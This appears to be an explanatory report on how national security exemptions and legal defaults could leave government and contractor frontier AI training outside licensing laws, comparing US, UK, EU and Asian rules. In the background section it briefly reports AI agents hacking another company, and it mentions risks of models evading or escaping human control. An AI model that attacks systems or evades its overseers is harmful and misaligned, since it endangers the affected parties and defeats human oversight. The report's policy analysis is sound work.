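# National security exemptions and government AI projects outside domestic licensing

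## What a licence for frontier AI would control

A national security exemption is a provision, or sometimes only a legal default, that leaves defence, intelligence or other state security work outside a rule that binds everyone else. The rule at issue here is the licensing of frontier models, which the United States does not yet require. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached, and licensing means a legal rule that forbids training or releasing certain models without prior permission from a public authority. If Congress applied such a rule only to private companies, a military or intelligence programme could train a model that a company would need permission to train. An exempt project is AI development that needs no licence because of such an exemption, whoever carries it out.

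The idea of licensing gained ground in 2026. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, that summer, and that Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, published an essay in September urging a slower pace. A poll that month, cited in AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), found that 64% of Americans thought AI had been developing "too fast". Some supporters of licensing want only tests of dangerous models. Others hope for a slowdown, meaning that the first developer to reach a given level of capability gets there later than one would have with no rule. An exemption matters most to the second group, because a single well-equipped project that carries on can reach that level even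 if everyone else has slowed down.

### How a licence works, step by step

No American statute sets out a licensing procedure for AI models, but the steps are familiar from other permission rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, specifies several of them. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the bill's terms.

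The Hawley–Blumenthal bill uses a compute threshold as the trigger for this procedure. It would cover any model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training starts, whereas nobody can predict with the same confidence what the finished model will be able to do. For example, a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need 3 × 10^11 seconds for a run of 3 × 10^26 operations, so 40,000 such chips would finish in 7.5 million seconds, a little under three months. Anyone who knows the size of the cluster and how long it is booked for can therefore tell whether a planned run will cross the threshold.

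The drawback is that developers get more capability out of each computing operation every year, so models below a threshold fixed today will in time be as capable as the ones it now covers. The bill would allow the Secretary of Energy to propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

A developer above the threshold would apply for permission. The application would presumably name the developer and the computing site, give the planned size of the training run and describe the safeguards. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Department of Energy could also demand code, training data, details of the architecture and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model itself. Officials would then evaluate the model. The department would have 90 days from enactment to launch standardised tests, some classified, for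 dangers that include loss of human control, threats to critical infrastructure and foreign adversaries' use of a model as a weapon.

If the results satisfy the authority, it grants the licence, normally with conditions such as protecting the weights against theft, reporting any incident, or limiting who may use the model. If not, it refuses, and the developer has to change the plan or give it up. Penalties enforce the refusal. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill, for example, carries steep daily fines.

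That bill makes deployment, but not training, conditional on compliance. A licence to train applies before a model is built, while a licence to release applies afterwards. Either would constrain a company that makes its money by selling access. A licence to release is a much weaker constraint on a developer that intends to use its model only internally, unless the law defines release to include internal use.

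Licensing takes time even when the authority does not want to delay anyone. Developers must prepare files, evaluators must run tests, and if there are too few evaluators, applications queue. A condition may require the developer to retrain part of the model. Investors may also hold back money for a training run until the authority decides, in case it refuses. Developers seem to care a good deal about such delays, since they bargained over the length of a review that was only voluntary. The original White House draft of an executive order on AI allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model before release, and technology companies pushed for 14. The version President Donald Trump signed in June 2026 allowed 30, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models*. Industry representatives had argued that the longer window would slow product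 releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The public may wait more than 30 days even under the shorter review, because companies usually give a new model to selected partners first, as the law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*.

However, a training licence slows capability progress directly, while a late release slows it only indirectly, by cutting the revenue that pays for the next training run or by occupying staff. By the time a release is delayed, the developer has already reached the capability in question and can use the model in-house, including to write code for the next one.

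### Federal law in December 2026

The United States has no mandatory federal licence for AI models. An order that President Joe Biden signed in 2023 required companies to share the results of safety tests, but Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The nearest thing to a federal procedure now is Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026. Under the order, the Director of the National Security Agency, the electronic intelligence service, uses a classified benchmarking process to decide how capable at cyber operations a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The threshold therefore depends on tested capability rather than the number of computing operations, and it can apply only once there is a model to test. Developers may ask the government whether a model under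 development qualifies. They may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners.

All of this is voluntary. Section 3(c) of the order states that the order does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, officials may draw the criteria narrowly, or the review may be too short to find the risks. Outsiders cannot check how wide these gaps are because the framework has been kept private. Officials briefed a handful of firms on the finished version and told them it would not be published, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold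 fuels industry concerns*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that outsiders could not establish which models it covers.

Three days after the order, Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which concerns the government's own use of AI. It directs defence and intelligence agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that the agencies' staff get wide access to the best frontier models. The systems they adopt are to be reliable, controllable and lawful. In the Congressional Research Service's account, these are instructions to the agencies themselves, and no separate body grants or refuses permission.

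Trump and the leading AI companies have also had a voluntary accord since September, and its deadlines apply only to companies. At a meeting on 3 December, the signatories agreed to hire external auditors for model safety by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

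### The dispute over de facto licensing

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order with its disclaimer, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models from the frontier developer Anthropic, and the company withdrew both from public access. Export controls are a form of licensing, under which companies need government permission to send certain goods or technology to foreigners. Officials had worried about Mythos since April because it could find weaknesses in the computer systems of banks, governments and hospitals. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described the move by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, as "effectively creating a licensing regime" that could come to affect other laboratories.

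The administration next asked OpenAI to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, and on 8 July it received approval for a broad launch.

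*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, a paper from the Center for American Progress, bases its case mainly on these events. The Center, a think tank close to the Democrats, argues that the government now decides what standards a model must meet, who sees it early and when the public may have it, and that its steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does. It also objects that Congress never authorised any of this, that the criteria are secret, and that every other developer has seen what happened to Anthropic and will treat a request as an order. It fears that an administration could favour one company by approving its model and holding back a competitor's without publishing a reason. The Center accepts that a president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and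 judicial review.

Opponents of regulation use the same phrase. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was concocting a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that limits on access would undercut the president's own pro-innovation strategy, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). By mid-July, Constantin (2026) was reporting in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that the administration dictated which companies could use new models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

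A White House official denied to Quartz (2026) that the government approves private releases, and said that any contact with the laboratories is voluntary and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

On paper the denial fits the OpenAI episode, since OpenAI itself spoke of a request, but it does not fit the case of Anthropic, which lost two products to a legal control. The Center calls that action a stark contradiction of the June order, and it has a point if the order is read as a promise. Legally, though, the two are fairly easy to reconcile, because section 3(c) limits only what section 3 authorises, and section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control.

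Still, federal practice falls well short of full licensing. The government has published no threshold for when a developer must apply, and there is no application to file. Both episodes concerned who could use finished models, and in neither did the government stop a training run. The pressure worked because the companies wanted to sell their models, often to the government itself, which Fenwick describes as a significant customer. Such pressure does not work on an agency that builds a model for its own use.

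### What the midterm result may change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and will take control in January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). They will choose the committee chairs, call the witnesses and schedule votes on bills. Scheduling matters because, as of 17 September, no bill in the House's main AI package had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

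The proposals include federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports, but AP found no clear consensus on which of them could make it into a final law. Lawmakers also haven't settled whether a federal rule should override state ones. Several of the bills would not require a licence, which a developer would need before starting work. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work in the face of "imminent catastrophic risk".

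Trump has dismissed the industry's own calls for a slower pace, and he can still veto legislation. Democrats would need four Republican senators to end debate on most bills. Overriding a veto with every member voting would take eleven Republican senators and about thirty House Republicans. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) identifies openings for legislation on subjects that interest both parties, but describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under divided government.

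### Four kinds of developer and a test case

The effect of a licence will depend on who trains the model, whatever Congress writes. The simplest case is a company that builds a model with its own money and sells access to the public. It would be a licensed developer, meaning a company or other body that must hold a licence to train or release a frontier model. It would lose income if it were refused a licence, and any fine would cost its owners money.

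A contractor is a private company that does work for the government under contract, and it may also sell to the public. OpenAI, for example, sells to anyone and also has a contract to provide AI services on the Defense Department's classified systems. If a contractor trains a model that an agency has ordered, the need for a licence depends on whether the law applies according to who does the work or whom the work is for.

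An agency may also build a system with its own staff on government machines. It has no sales to lose, and a fine would only move money between public accounts. The last kind is the state-directed project, in which private or public-private bodies do frontier development under government instruction, funding or control. For example, several companies might pool chips and researchers in a programme directed by a government department. Unlike an ordinary contract for a defined product, state direction can extend to who works on what and when, and the companies may keep some of the results for their own business.

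Real projects will mix these kinds, and a hypothetical training run that mixes them thoroughly can be used to test any rule. In this example, a US national laboratory trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Most national laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, and contractors operate nearly all of them, including this one. The laboratory starts with the weights of a private company's existing model and trains them further. Nobody intends to sell the result.

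As the law stood in early December 2026, the run needed no federal licence, because no AI training run did. The voluntary review under Executive Order 14409 is for developers planning a release, and no release is planned for this model. If Congress made a licence compulsory for every training run above 10^26 operations, it would be unclear who, if anyone, needed one for this run. The company that made the original model may hold a licence for it but is not doing the new training. The contractor's employees run the machines on the government's behalf. The department owns the site and, under a scheme like Hawley and Blumenthal's, would also be the body that evaluates the model.

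## How a law can miss the government without saying so

Suppose Congress passed a one-sentence law: "No person may train a model above 10^26 operations without a licence." Under the rules American courts use to interpret statutes, this law would probably not apply to the federal government, even though it contains no national security exemption and most readers would take it to cover everybody.

### The word "person"

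American courts presume that "person" in a federal statute does not include the federal government. The leading recent decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Return Mail, Inc. v. United States Postal Service* (2019). Return Mail owned a patent on a way of processing undeliverable post and sued the Postal Service for using it without permission. The Postal Service asked the Patent Office to review the patent under a 2011 statute that lets "a person" other than the owner request a review, and the Patent Office's board cancelled the patent claims. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the Postal Service could not request the review because a federal agency was not a "person" under that statute.

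The majority relied on the Dictionary Act, which supplies default meanings for words in federal statutes. Since 1947 its definition of "person" has listed corporations, companies, associations, firms, partnerships, societies, joint stock companies and individuals, but not the government. A court may still find that a statute covers the government, but only if the statute's text or context affirmatively shows that Congress meant it to.

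The Postal Service argued that the presumption should be weaker when an agency claims a benefit than when someone tries to impose a liability on it. The Court disagreed, pointing to earlier cases in which the presumption had denied the government a benefit, such as a 1941 decision that the United States was not "any person" who could sue for triple damages under antitrust law. It also repeated that the presumption applies with particular force when a party claims that Congress has made the government liable for something new. A duty to obtain a licence is closer to a liability than to a benefit, so an agency that trained a large model would have a stronger claim to the presumption than the Postal Service had.

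The majority gave little weight to the argument that including the government would further a statute's broad purpose, because statutes rarely contain every measure that would serve their aims. That reasoning makes it harder to argue that Congress must have meant to include federal agencies because a dangerous model is no less dangerous when an agency trains it. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, would have considered the statute's purpose and subject matter, its legislative history and the executive's own interpretation. Under his approach, a law passed to prevent the loss of human control over AI might well bind agencies, but that argument is hard to win because six justices ruled against him in 2019.

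Other provisions of the same statute can help show whether "person" includes the government, though less than one might expect. American patent law uses the word in at least 18 places, plainly including the government in some and plainly excluding it in others, and the majority refused to infer anything from this mixed usage. However, it accepted that one section, which expressly allows federal agencies to apply for patents, brings them within "person" in the neighbouring rules on applications. Similarly, if Congress wrote that a federal agency "may apply" for an AI licence, a court would probably read the rules on applications as covering agencies, but it could still hold that the agency did not have to apply.

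The surest remedy is to define "person" to include every department and agency of the United States. Drafters can also create the gap by using a narrower noun than "person." President Biden's revoked order on AI, for example, required reports from "companies" developing powerful models, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, and an agency that builds a model with its own staff is not a company.

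### Who trains the model at a national laboratory

In the test case, a contractor runs the laboratory for the Department of Energy. Under the federal one-line law, the department itself would probably not need a licence, but on a plain reading the contractor would, because companies are on the Dictionary Act's list.

The department's lawyers would say that the government, not the contractor, is training the model. The department owns the machines, orders the run and supervises it, so a licensing authority that could refuse the contractor could in practice refuse the department. They could cite *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), in which the Supreme Court restated an old rule that general words in a statute do not take away the government's existing rights. The licensing authority's lawyers would answer that Congress chose a word that includes companies and could easily have exempted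 the operators of federal laboratories.

The authority's argument seems stronger, at least before judges who, like the 2019 majority, start from the Dictionary Act and ask for contrary evidence in the text. But a court might still decide that Congress did not intend a licensing office to stop a weapons laboratory's work by refusing permission to the firm that runs the building.

The answer would change if federal employees did the training. The list also includes individuals, so read literally, the law would require a licence from the civil servant who started the run. Few judges would accept that reading, because an agency can act only through people and the presumption would then protect very little. Oddly, the same run on the same machines might need a licence if a contractor's employees carried it out, but not if federal employees did.

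The one-line law does not define "train", so the company that supplied the original weights might need a new licence if its engineers worked on the training run.

### When a state writes the law

If a state legislature enacted the same sentence, the main obstacle to applying it to the federal government would be the Constitution, which makes federal law supreme over state law. Courts have long concluded from this that a state may not regulate the federal government's activities unless Congress clearly consents. In 1920 Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Supreme Court that a state may not make federal staff stop work until a state official has examined them and found them competent. The case concerned a government mail truck driver who had no Maryland driving licence.

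In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the point to industrial sites. Congress had amended the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, in 1970, after a Senate committee described federal agencies as "notoriously laggard" in reducing their own pollution. A new section 118 required agencies to comply with state air pollution requirements to the same extent as any person. Kentucky barred any person from operating a source of air pollution without a state permit, so state officials asked several federal facilities to apply for one. These included Fort Knox, two power plants of the Tennessee Valley Authority (a federal power producer) and a uranium enrichment plant at Paducah, which Union Carbide ran for the Atomic Energy Commission.

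Every facility refused to apply, although each supplied or offered the information the application form asked for. Kentucky sued and lost by seven votes to two. The Court agreed that section 118 obliged the facilities to meet Kentucky's emission limits and timetables, but not to get permits. A facility without a permit would have had to close even if it met every limit, so requiring permits would have given the state a veto over federal work. The justices found no "clear and unambiguous" sign that Congress had granted such a veto. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Other End-of-Term Supreme Court Decisions* (1976) noted that the Court reached the same result for water pollution permits on the same day.

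Kentucky had defined "person" to include government agencies. Congress could use that definition to bring federal agencies under a federal licence, but Kentucky could not use it to bring them under a state one, because no state can consent on Congress's behalf. The case also shows that consent to one kind of rule does not extend to another. If Congress told its agencies to obey state AI safety requirements but did not mention licences, a state could perhaps require a federal laboratory to protect its model weights to a certain standard, but it could not require the laboratory to get a licence before a training run.

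The ruling had a practical drawback that the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises on procedure, had foreseen. In 1975 it warned that denying states this authority would leave only "fragmentary and ineffective" federal procedures, and it wanted Congress to put a single federal agency in charge of making federal facilities comply with the standards. The justices conceded that states might run their pollution plans less effectively without authority over federal sites, but said Congress needed only to amend the Act if it wanted a different result.

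In 1977, about a year after the Court's decision, Congress ended the default for air pollution by amending section 118 in plain words. The section now subjects federal facilities to procedural requirements, expressly including permits, as well as limits on pollution. The president can still exempt particular facilities.

Courts read federal consent to state regulation narrowly, even when the consent is plain. In 2018 Washington State made it easier for certain workers at Hanford, a former nuclear weapons site, to win compensation for illness or injury. The law applied only to people working for the United States, most of them employees of contractors. A federal statute allows states to apply their compensation laws to federal sites, but in *United States v. Washington* (2022) the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute did not clearly allow a law that singled out the federal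 government and its contractors for worse treatment. A state AI rule written only for federal laboratories, to cover developers that a federal licence misses, would fail for the same reason.

### Contractors on federal property and elsewhere

A contractor gets some of this protection, depending on where it works and for what purpose. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goodyear Atomic Corp. v. Miller* (1988) arose at another uranium enrichment plant, near Piketon, Ohio. The government owned the plant, and a private company, Goodyear Atomic, ran it. In 1980 Esto Miller, a maintenance mechanic, fell from a scaffold and broke his ankle, apparently after his glove caught on a protruding bolt. He received about $9,000 in compensation, then claimed an additional award because the bolt broke a state safety rule. Ohio law set the additional award at 15% to 50% of the basic sum, and the company would pay for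 it through higher insurance premiums.

The Court held that a federally owned facility performing a federal function is immune from direct state regulation even when a private contractor does the work, unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. It relied on the Kentucky case, in which a private company had also been running the Paducah plant. Miller still won because a 1936 statute allowed states to apply their compensation laws to federal premises as if the premises were their own. The Court did not decide whether the additional award would have counted as direct regulation without that statute.

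In the test case, the state's one-line law would therefore almost certainly fail. The laboratory is federal property, the contractor works there under the department's supervision, and the model is for the department. Congress has passed nothing that subjects federal AI work to state licences. Ordering safety tests instead of requiring a licence would not help, because the U.S. Supreme Court saw no important difference between requiring a permit and ordering a federal facility to comply with state rules. In both cases the state would be dictating how the federal work is done.

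Now suppose the same contractor trained the same model in its own data centre. The work would still be for the government but no longer on government property, and a general state licence would probably apply. The U.S. Supreme Court describes federal immunity as a bar on state laws that regulate the United States directly or discriminate against it or its contractors, and a licence that every developer needs does neither. The contractor could still argue that the state law conflicted with a federal statute, and a court would then have to examine what Congress had enacted.

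The hardest cases fall between these two. The government might own the chips but rent the building, or a company might install its own cluster on the grounds of a national laboratory and use half of it for commercial work. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether either arrangement is a federal facility performing a federal function. The table gives the likely answers for simpler arrangements.

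| Who trains the model | Federal one-line law | State one-line law |
|---|---|---|
| Federal employees on government machines | Probably no licence | No licence |
| Contractor running a federal laboratory (the test case) | Probably a licence, but open to dispute | No licence |
| Contractor in its own data centre, working for an agency | Licence | Probably a licence, if the law treats all developers alike |
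| Company building a model to sell | Licence | Licence |

### Crown immunity in Britain

British law reaches a similar result through a different rule. A statute does not bind the Crown, here meaning the central government and its servants, unless Parliament says so expressly or by "necessary implication". Paul Black, a prisoner with heart disease, tested the limits of this rule in the UK Supreme Court in *R (on the application of Black) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2017). He complained that staff and inmates smoked in parts of his prison where smoking was prohibited, and he wanted confidential access to the phone line on which the public could report breaches of the smoking ban in the Health Act 2006. The government replied that the Act did not bind the Crown, so local authorities had no role in enforcing it there.

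A fair amount of evidence supported Black. None of the government's consultation papers had suggested that public buildings would be exempt from the ban, and prisons appeared among the places that might need special arrangements, which would have been unnecessary if the Act did not cover them. The Prison Service had assumed it had to comply. When a parliamentary committee noticed in 2005 that ministers had not mentioned Crown immunity, it called the omission "extraordinary". The government answered that it had followed the usual convention, and that its buildings would become smoke-free anyway, in the spirit of the legislation.

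Black won in the High Court but lost in the Court of Appeal and then unanimously in the Supreme Court. The Supreme Court held that Parliament would have expressly included the Crown if it had meant the ban to bind it, according to the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2017). 1 Crown Office Row's *R (Black) v Secretary of State for Justice [2017] UKSC 81* (2017) reports that the justices reached this conclusion "not without considerable reluctance", and that they considered academic criticisms of the presumption but declined to abolish it.

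The rule has exempted the government from permission requirements before. In a 1989 Scottish case, the Ministry of Defence had coned off part of a public road without consent from the roads authority or the planning authority, and the House of Lords held that it had needed neither. According to the barristers' chambers 6KBW, the rule also applies to criminal statutes and covers individuals in the public service of the Crown. Criminal penalties for unlicensed training would therefore not, by themselves, apply to a ministry's engineers.

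If Parliament passed the one-line law, a Ministry of Defence laboratory could probably ignore it. The best argument against this comes from a 1947 decision of the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for much of the British Empire. The court accepted that a statute binds the Crown if its terms show that its purpose would otherwise be "wholly frustrated", but not merely because the law would work less smoothly. A lawyer could argue that an Act to stop anyone in Britain from reaching a dangerous capability fails completely if one government laboratory reaches it. The government would reply that the Act still controls every private developer, so most of its purpose survives. After *Black*, the government would be more likely to win, because the smoking ban also kept most of its effect without covering the prisons. Parliament could remove the doubt by adding a clause stating that the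 Act binds the Crown.

### Secrecy as a bar to enforcement

Black knew where people were smoking, but the people who would enforce a licence may not know that a classified training run exists. A licensing authority normally learns of a run because the developer applies, so it may never hear of a project that need not apply. Kentucky made much the same point about its pollution permits, which it described to the U.S. Supreme Court as the mechanism through which it could compel facilities to produce data. But Kentucky already knew where the federal plants were, and their managers were willing to share their figures.

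A training run is much easier to hide than smoke from a power station. Outsiders may notice that an agency has bought many chips or that a site draws a lot of electricity, but they cannot tell from this whether the chips are training one very large model, running physics simulations or answering queries with existing models. The training run in the test case could end within three months, and the authority might not hear of it until the model was finished.

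Defining "person" to include government agencies would bring them under the law, but the law might still be hard to enforce against classified projects. Inspectors would need security clearances, and the agency would have to tell them about the project. If officials wrongly believed that their run was below the threshold, or that "train" did not cover further work on an existing model, they could proceed, and no one outside the project could challenge them.

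Courts also depend on outsiders for information. The Clean Air Act allows any person, including a state, to sue a federal facility that breaks an emission limit, but the plaintiff has to know enough to allege the breach. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a foreign surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and campaigners who brought it could not show that the government was intercepting their communications or was about to. A plaintiff who is allowed to sue may still not obtain the evidence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Court allowed the Air Force to withhold its accident report from the widows of men killed in a military plane crash, because the report might reveal military secrets.

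Without enforcement, compliance depends on the agencies' goodwill, which the history of the Clean Air Act suggests is unreliable. Congress first asked federal agencies to cooperate in reducing air pollution in 1959, and by 1970 it had concluded that asking was not enough. It could reach that conclusion because state officials and nearby residents could see the federal pollution.

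## Exemptions written into AI laws and bills

When a statute excludes the government only by default, lawyers can dispute the exclusion. Several legislatures have settled the question by writing explicit exemptions. Some exempt AI built for a military purpose, while others exempt projects controlled by particular officials or risks that come from the government's own activities. A law can also apply only to products on a market, so it does not cover an agency that keeps its model to itself, even without an exemption. For a training run, this limit usually matters more than any national security clause.

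The enacted laws discussed here mostly require developers to publish safety plans, document their models or report incidents, and none sets up a full licence of the kind described earlier. But drafters of a licence would probably start from the wording of these laws' exemptions, and American legislators have already carried a clause about the government from a state law into a federal bill.

### The European "exclusively" test

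The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most of its duties on the "provider", which can be a company or a "public authority, agency or other body", so it raises few of the doubts that surround the American word "person". Article 2(3) exempts AI systems placed on the market, put into service or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever type of body does the work. A targeting system is therefore exempt whether a ministry or a contractor builds it. The European Commission's 2021 proposal excluded only military systems, and the member states' governments added national security during the negotiations.

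Recital 24, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, covers systems with both military and civilian uses. A company that sells one system to both hospitals and the army must comply with the Act, although the army's military use of the system is exempt. If the army adopts a system sold only to civilians, the army's use is outside the Act. If a civilian agency borrows a military system, even briefly, the system comes under the Act and the agency must make it comply.

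The rule on borrowed systems is a sensible safeguard for tools like surveillance software, because most of the harm comes from how people use them. It does much less to control a frontier model's capabilities, because training is over by the time a ministry lends the model to a civilian agency. The word "exclusively" also fits such a model badly. A ministry that orders a targeting system knows its purpose, but a general-purpose model can write code, plan logistics or help with chemistry, and its owner may not decide among these uses until long after training.

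It is less clear whether Article 2(3) covers general-purpose models. The Act sets separate duties for AI systems, such as chatbots, and for the general-purpose models on which they can be built. Providers of the most capable models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the weights. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the main American bills.

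The EU AI Act's exclusion for defence refers to "AI systems", while the exclusion for scientific research in the same article refers to "AI systems or AI models", so the omission of models from the defence clause could well be deliberate. If so, a company that supplied a model only to a defence ministry would still have to evaluate it and report incidents. The ministry's lawyers would rely on the opening words of Article 2(3), which preserve the member states' powers over national security "regardless of the type of entity" they entrust with the task. Their argument seems the stronger one for a classified project, though the omission leaves room for doubt.

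In practice, a government laboratory might never need to rely on Article 2(3). The Act's duties for models apply once a provider places a model on the market, which means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and the Act also excludes research and development before that point. A laboratory that trains a model for its own ministry does not supply it commercially. A contractor that trains a model in its own data centre and hands it over for payment comes closer to doing so, so the wording of Article 2(3) matters more to contractors than to agencies.

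### Presidential lists and ministerial control

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also bases its exemption on purpose. It does not apply to AI that is used only for defence or national security and is specified by presidential decree. An agency therefore cannot exempt a project merely by describing it as military, but the president can extend the list without returning to the legislature. The Act also counts state agencies among the "AI business operators" it covers, so a public research institute that offered a very large model for general use could have safety duties.

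The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" entirely. A state also need not apply the convention to activities "related to the protection of its national security interests", on the understanding that it respects international law, including its human-rights obligations. This wording is much looser than one limited to activities exclusively for national security. A model used by both an intelligence agency and a tax office might qualify, at least for its work with the agency. The convention also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

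Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in January 2025, based part of its exemption on who controlled a project. It excluded government institutions and any product, service or activity "under the direction or control of" the defence minister or the heads of the two main intelligence agencies, and it let the cabinet add other officials by regulation. This kind of exemption is the easiest to apply, because a signed contract or instruction could show who controls the project and nobody has to predict what the model will do. It is also the easiest to stretch. A company in a state-directed project could have trained a frontier model without following the Act, at least while the minister remained in control, even if it planned to sell the model afterwards. If the exemption were from a licence that took a long time to get, companies would have a good reason to seek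 ministerial direction.

### Laws that look at the public or at revenue

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of their algorithms, a process that resembles licensing a release. A military laboratory does not release its systems to the public, so these requirements do not apply to it. Chinese security law also contains an express military clause, in the Data Security Law of 2021, under which the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, makes the rules that protect military data.

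California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train models using more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law's definition of catastrophic risk, which developers must assess, excludes "lawful activity of the federal government." The law also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with the terms of a contract between a federal agency and a developer.

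For a contractor, the clause on contracts probably matters more. An intelligence agency might hire a company to develop a model under a contract that forbids it to tell anyone outside the project about a loss of control on a classified network. The contract would then override the company's duty under state law to report that incident. The agency's contract terms therefore determine how much of California's law applies to the work.

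The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law and has the same revenue test. Neither state could apply its law to a federal laboratory without clear authorization from Congress, the same rule that prevented Kentucky from requiring federal facilities to get air pollution permits.

### An agency with no revenue under the FRONTIER Act

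California's clause on federal activity reappears in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend dangerous development. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it in July with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and WLRN counted four more cosponsors. Three parts of its definitions matter for government projects: the clause on federal activity, a link to commerce, and tests of size.

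The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". Such a risk therefore cannot justify a suspension, because the trigger for one is an "imminent catastrophic risk", which the bill defines as a catastrophic risk that is present or impending.

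The clause can be read in at least two ways. On the narrow reading, it covers what the government does deliberately. If the military used a company's model in a lawful cyberattack, the company would not have to treat the damage as a risk of its product. On the broad reading, the clause also covers accidents. A government laboratory that trains a model is engaged in lawful activity, so the danger that the model escapes the laboratory's control is a risk "from" that activity.

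The other two items on the list favour the narrow reading. They exclude information the public can already get elsewhere, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. In both cases the developer is not really to blame. The same could be said of a supplier whose customer lawfully uses its product in war, but less easily of a laboratory that loses control of its own model. Still, the wording is broad enough for a government lawyer to argue the other way, and the word "lawful" does little to restrain an agency while no law restricts its training runs.

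The commerce requirements are a separate difficulty. A "frontier developer" must operate in interstate or foreign commerce, and the model must have been "made available or used in interstate or foreign commerce". The contractor in the test case probably meets the first condition because it buys equipment and hires staff across state lines. The model might not meet the second because it stays inside the laboratory. In *Circuit City Stores v. Adams* (2001), the U.S. Supreme Court read "in commerce" as narrower than "affecting commerce", the phrase Congress uses when it wants to regulate as much as the Constitution allows. If the laboratory shared the model with military bases in other states, officials could perhaps call that a use in interstate commerce, but that would be an unusual way to describe government work.

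The bill's requirements also depend on a developer's size. "Large" frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outside auditor. A developer counts as large if, over the previous 36 months, it had gross revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. "Very large" developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, also face assessments by licensed independent bodies.

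An agency can easily meet the spending test but not the revenue test, because money appropriated by Congress is not revenue in the ordinary sense. It could therefore spend $20 billion on AI and still not be a large developer. A few federal bodies do have substantial revenue, such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, which earns billions of dollars a year from electricity, but a weapons laboratory does not sell its main product.

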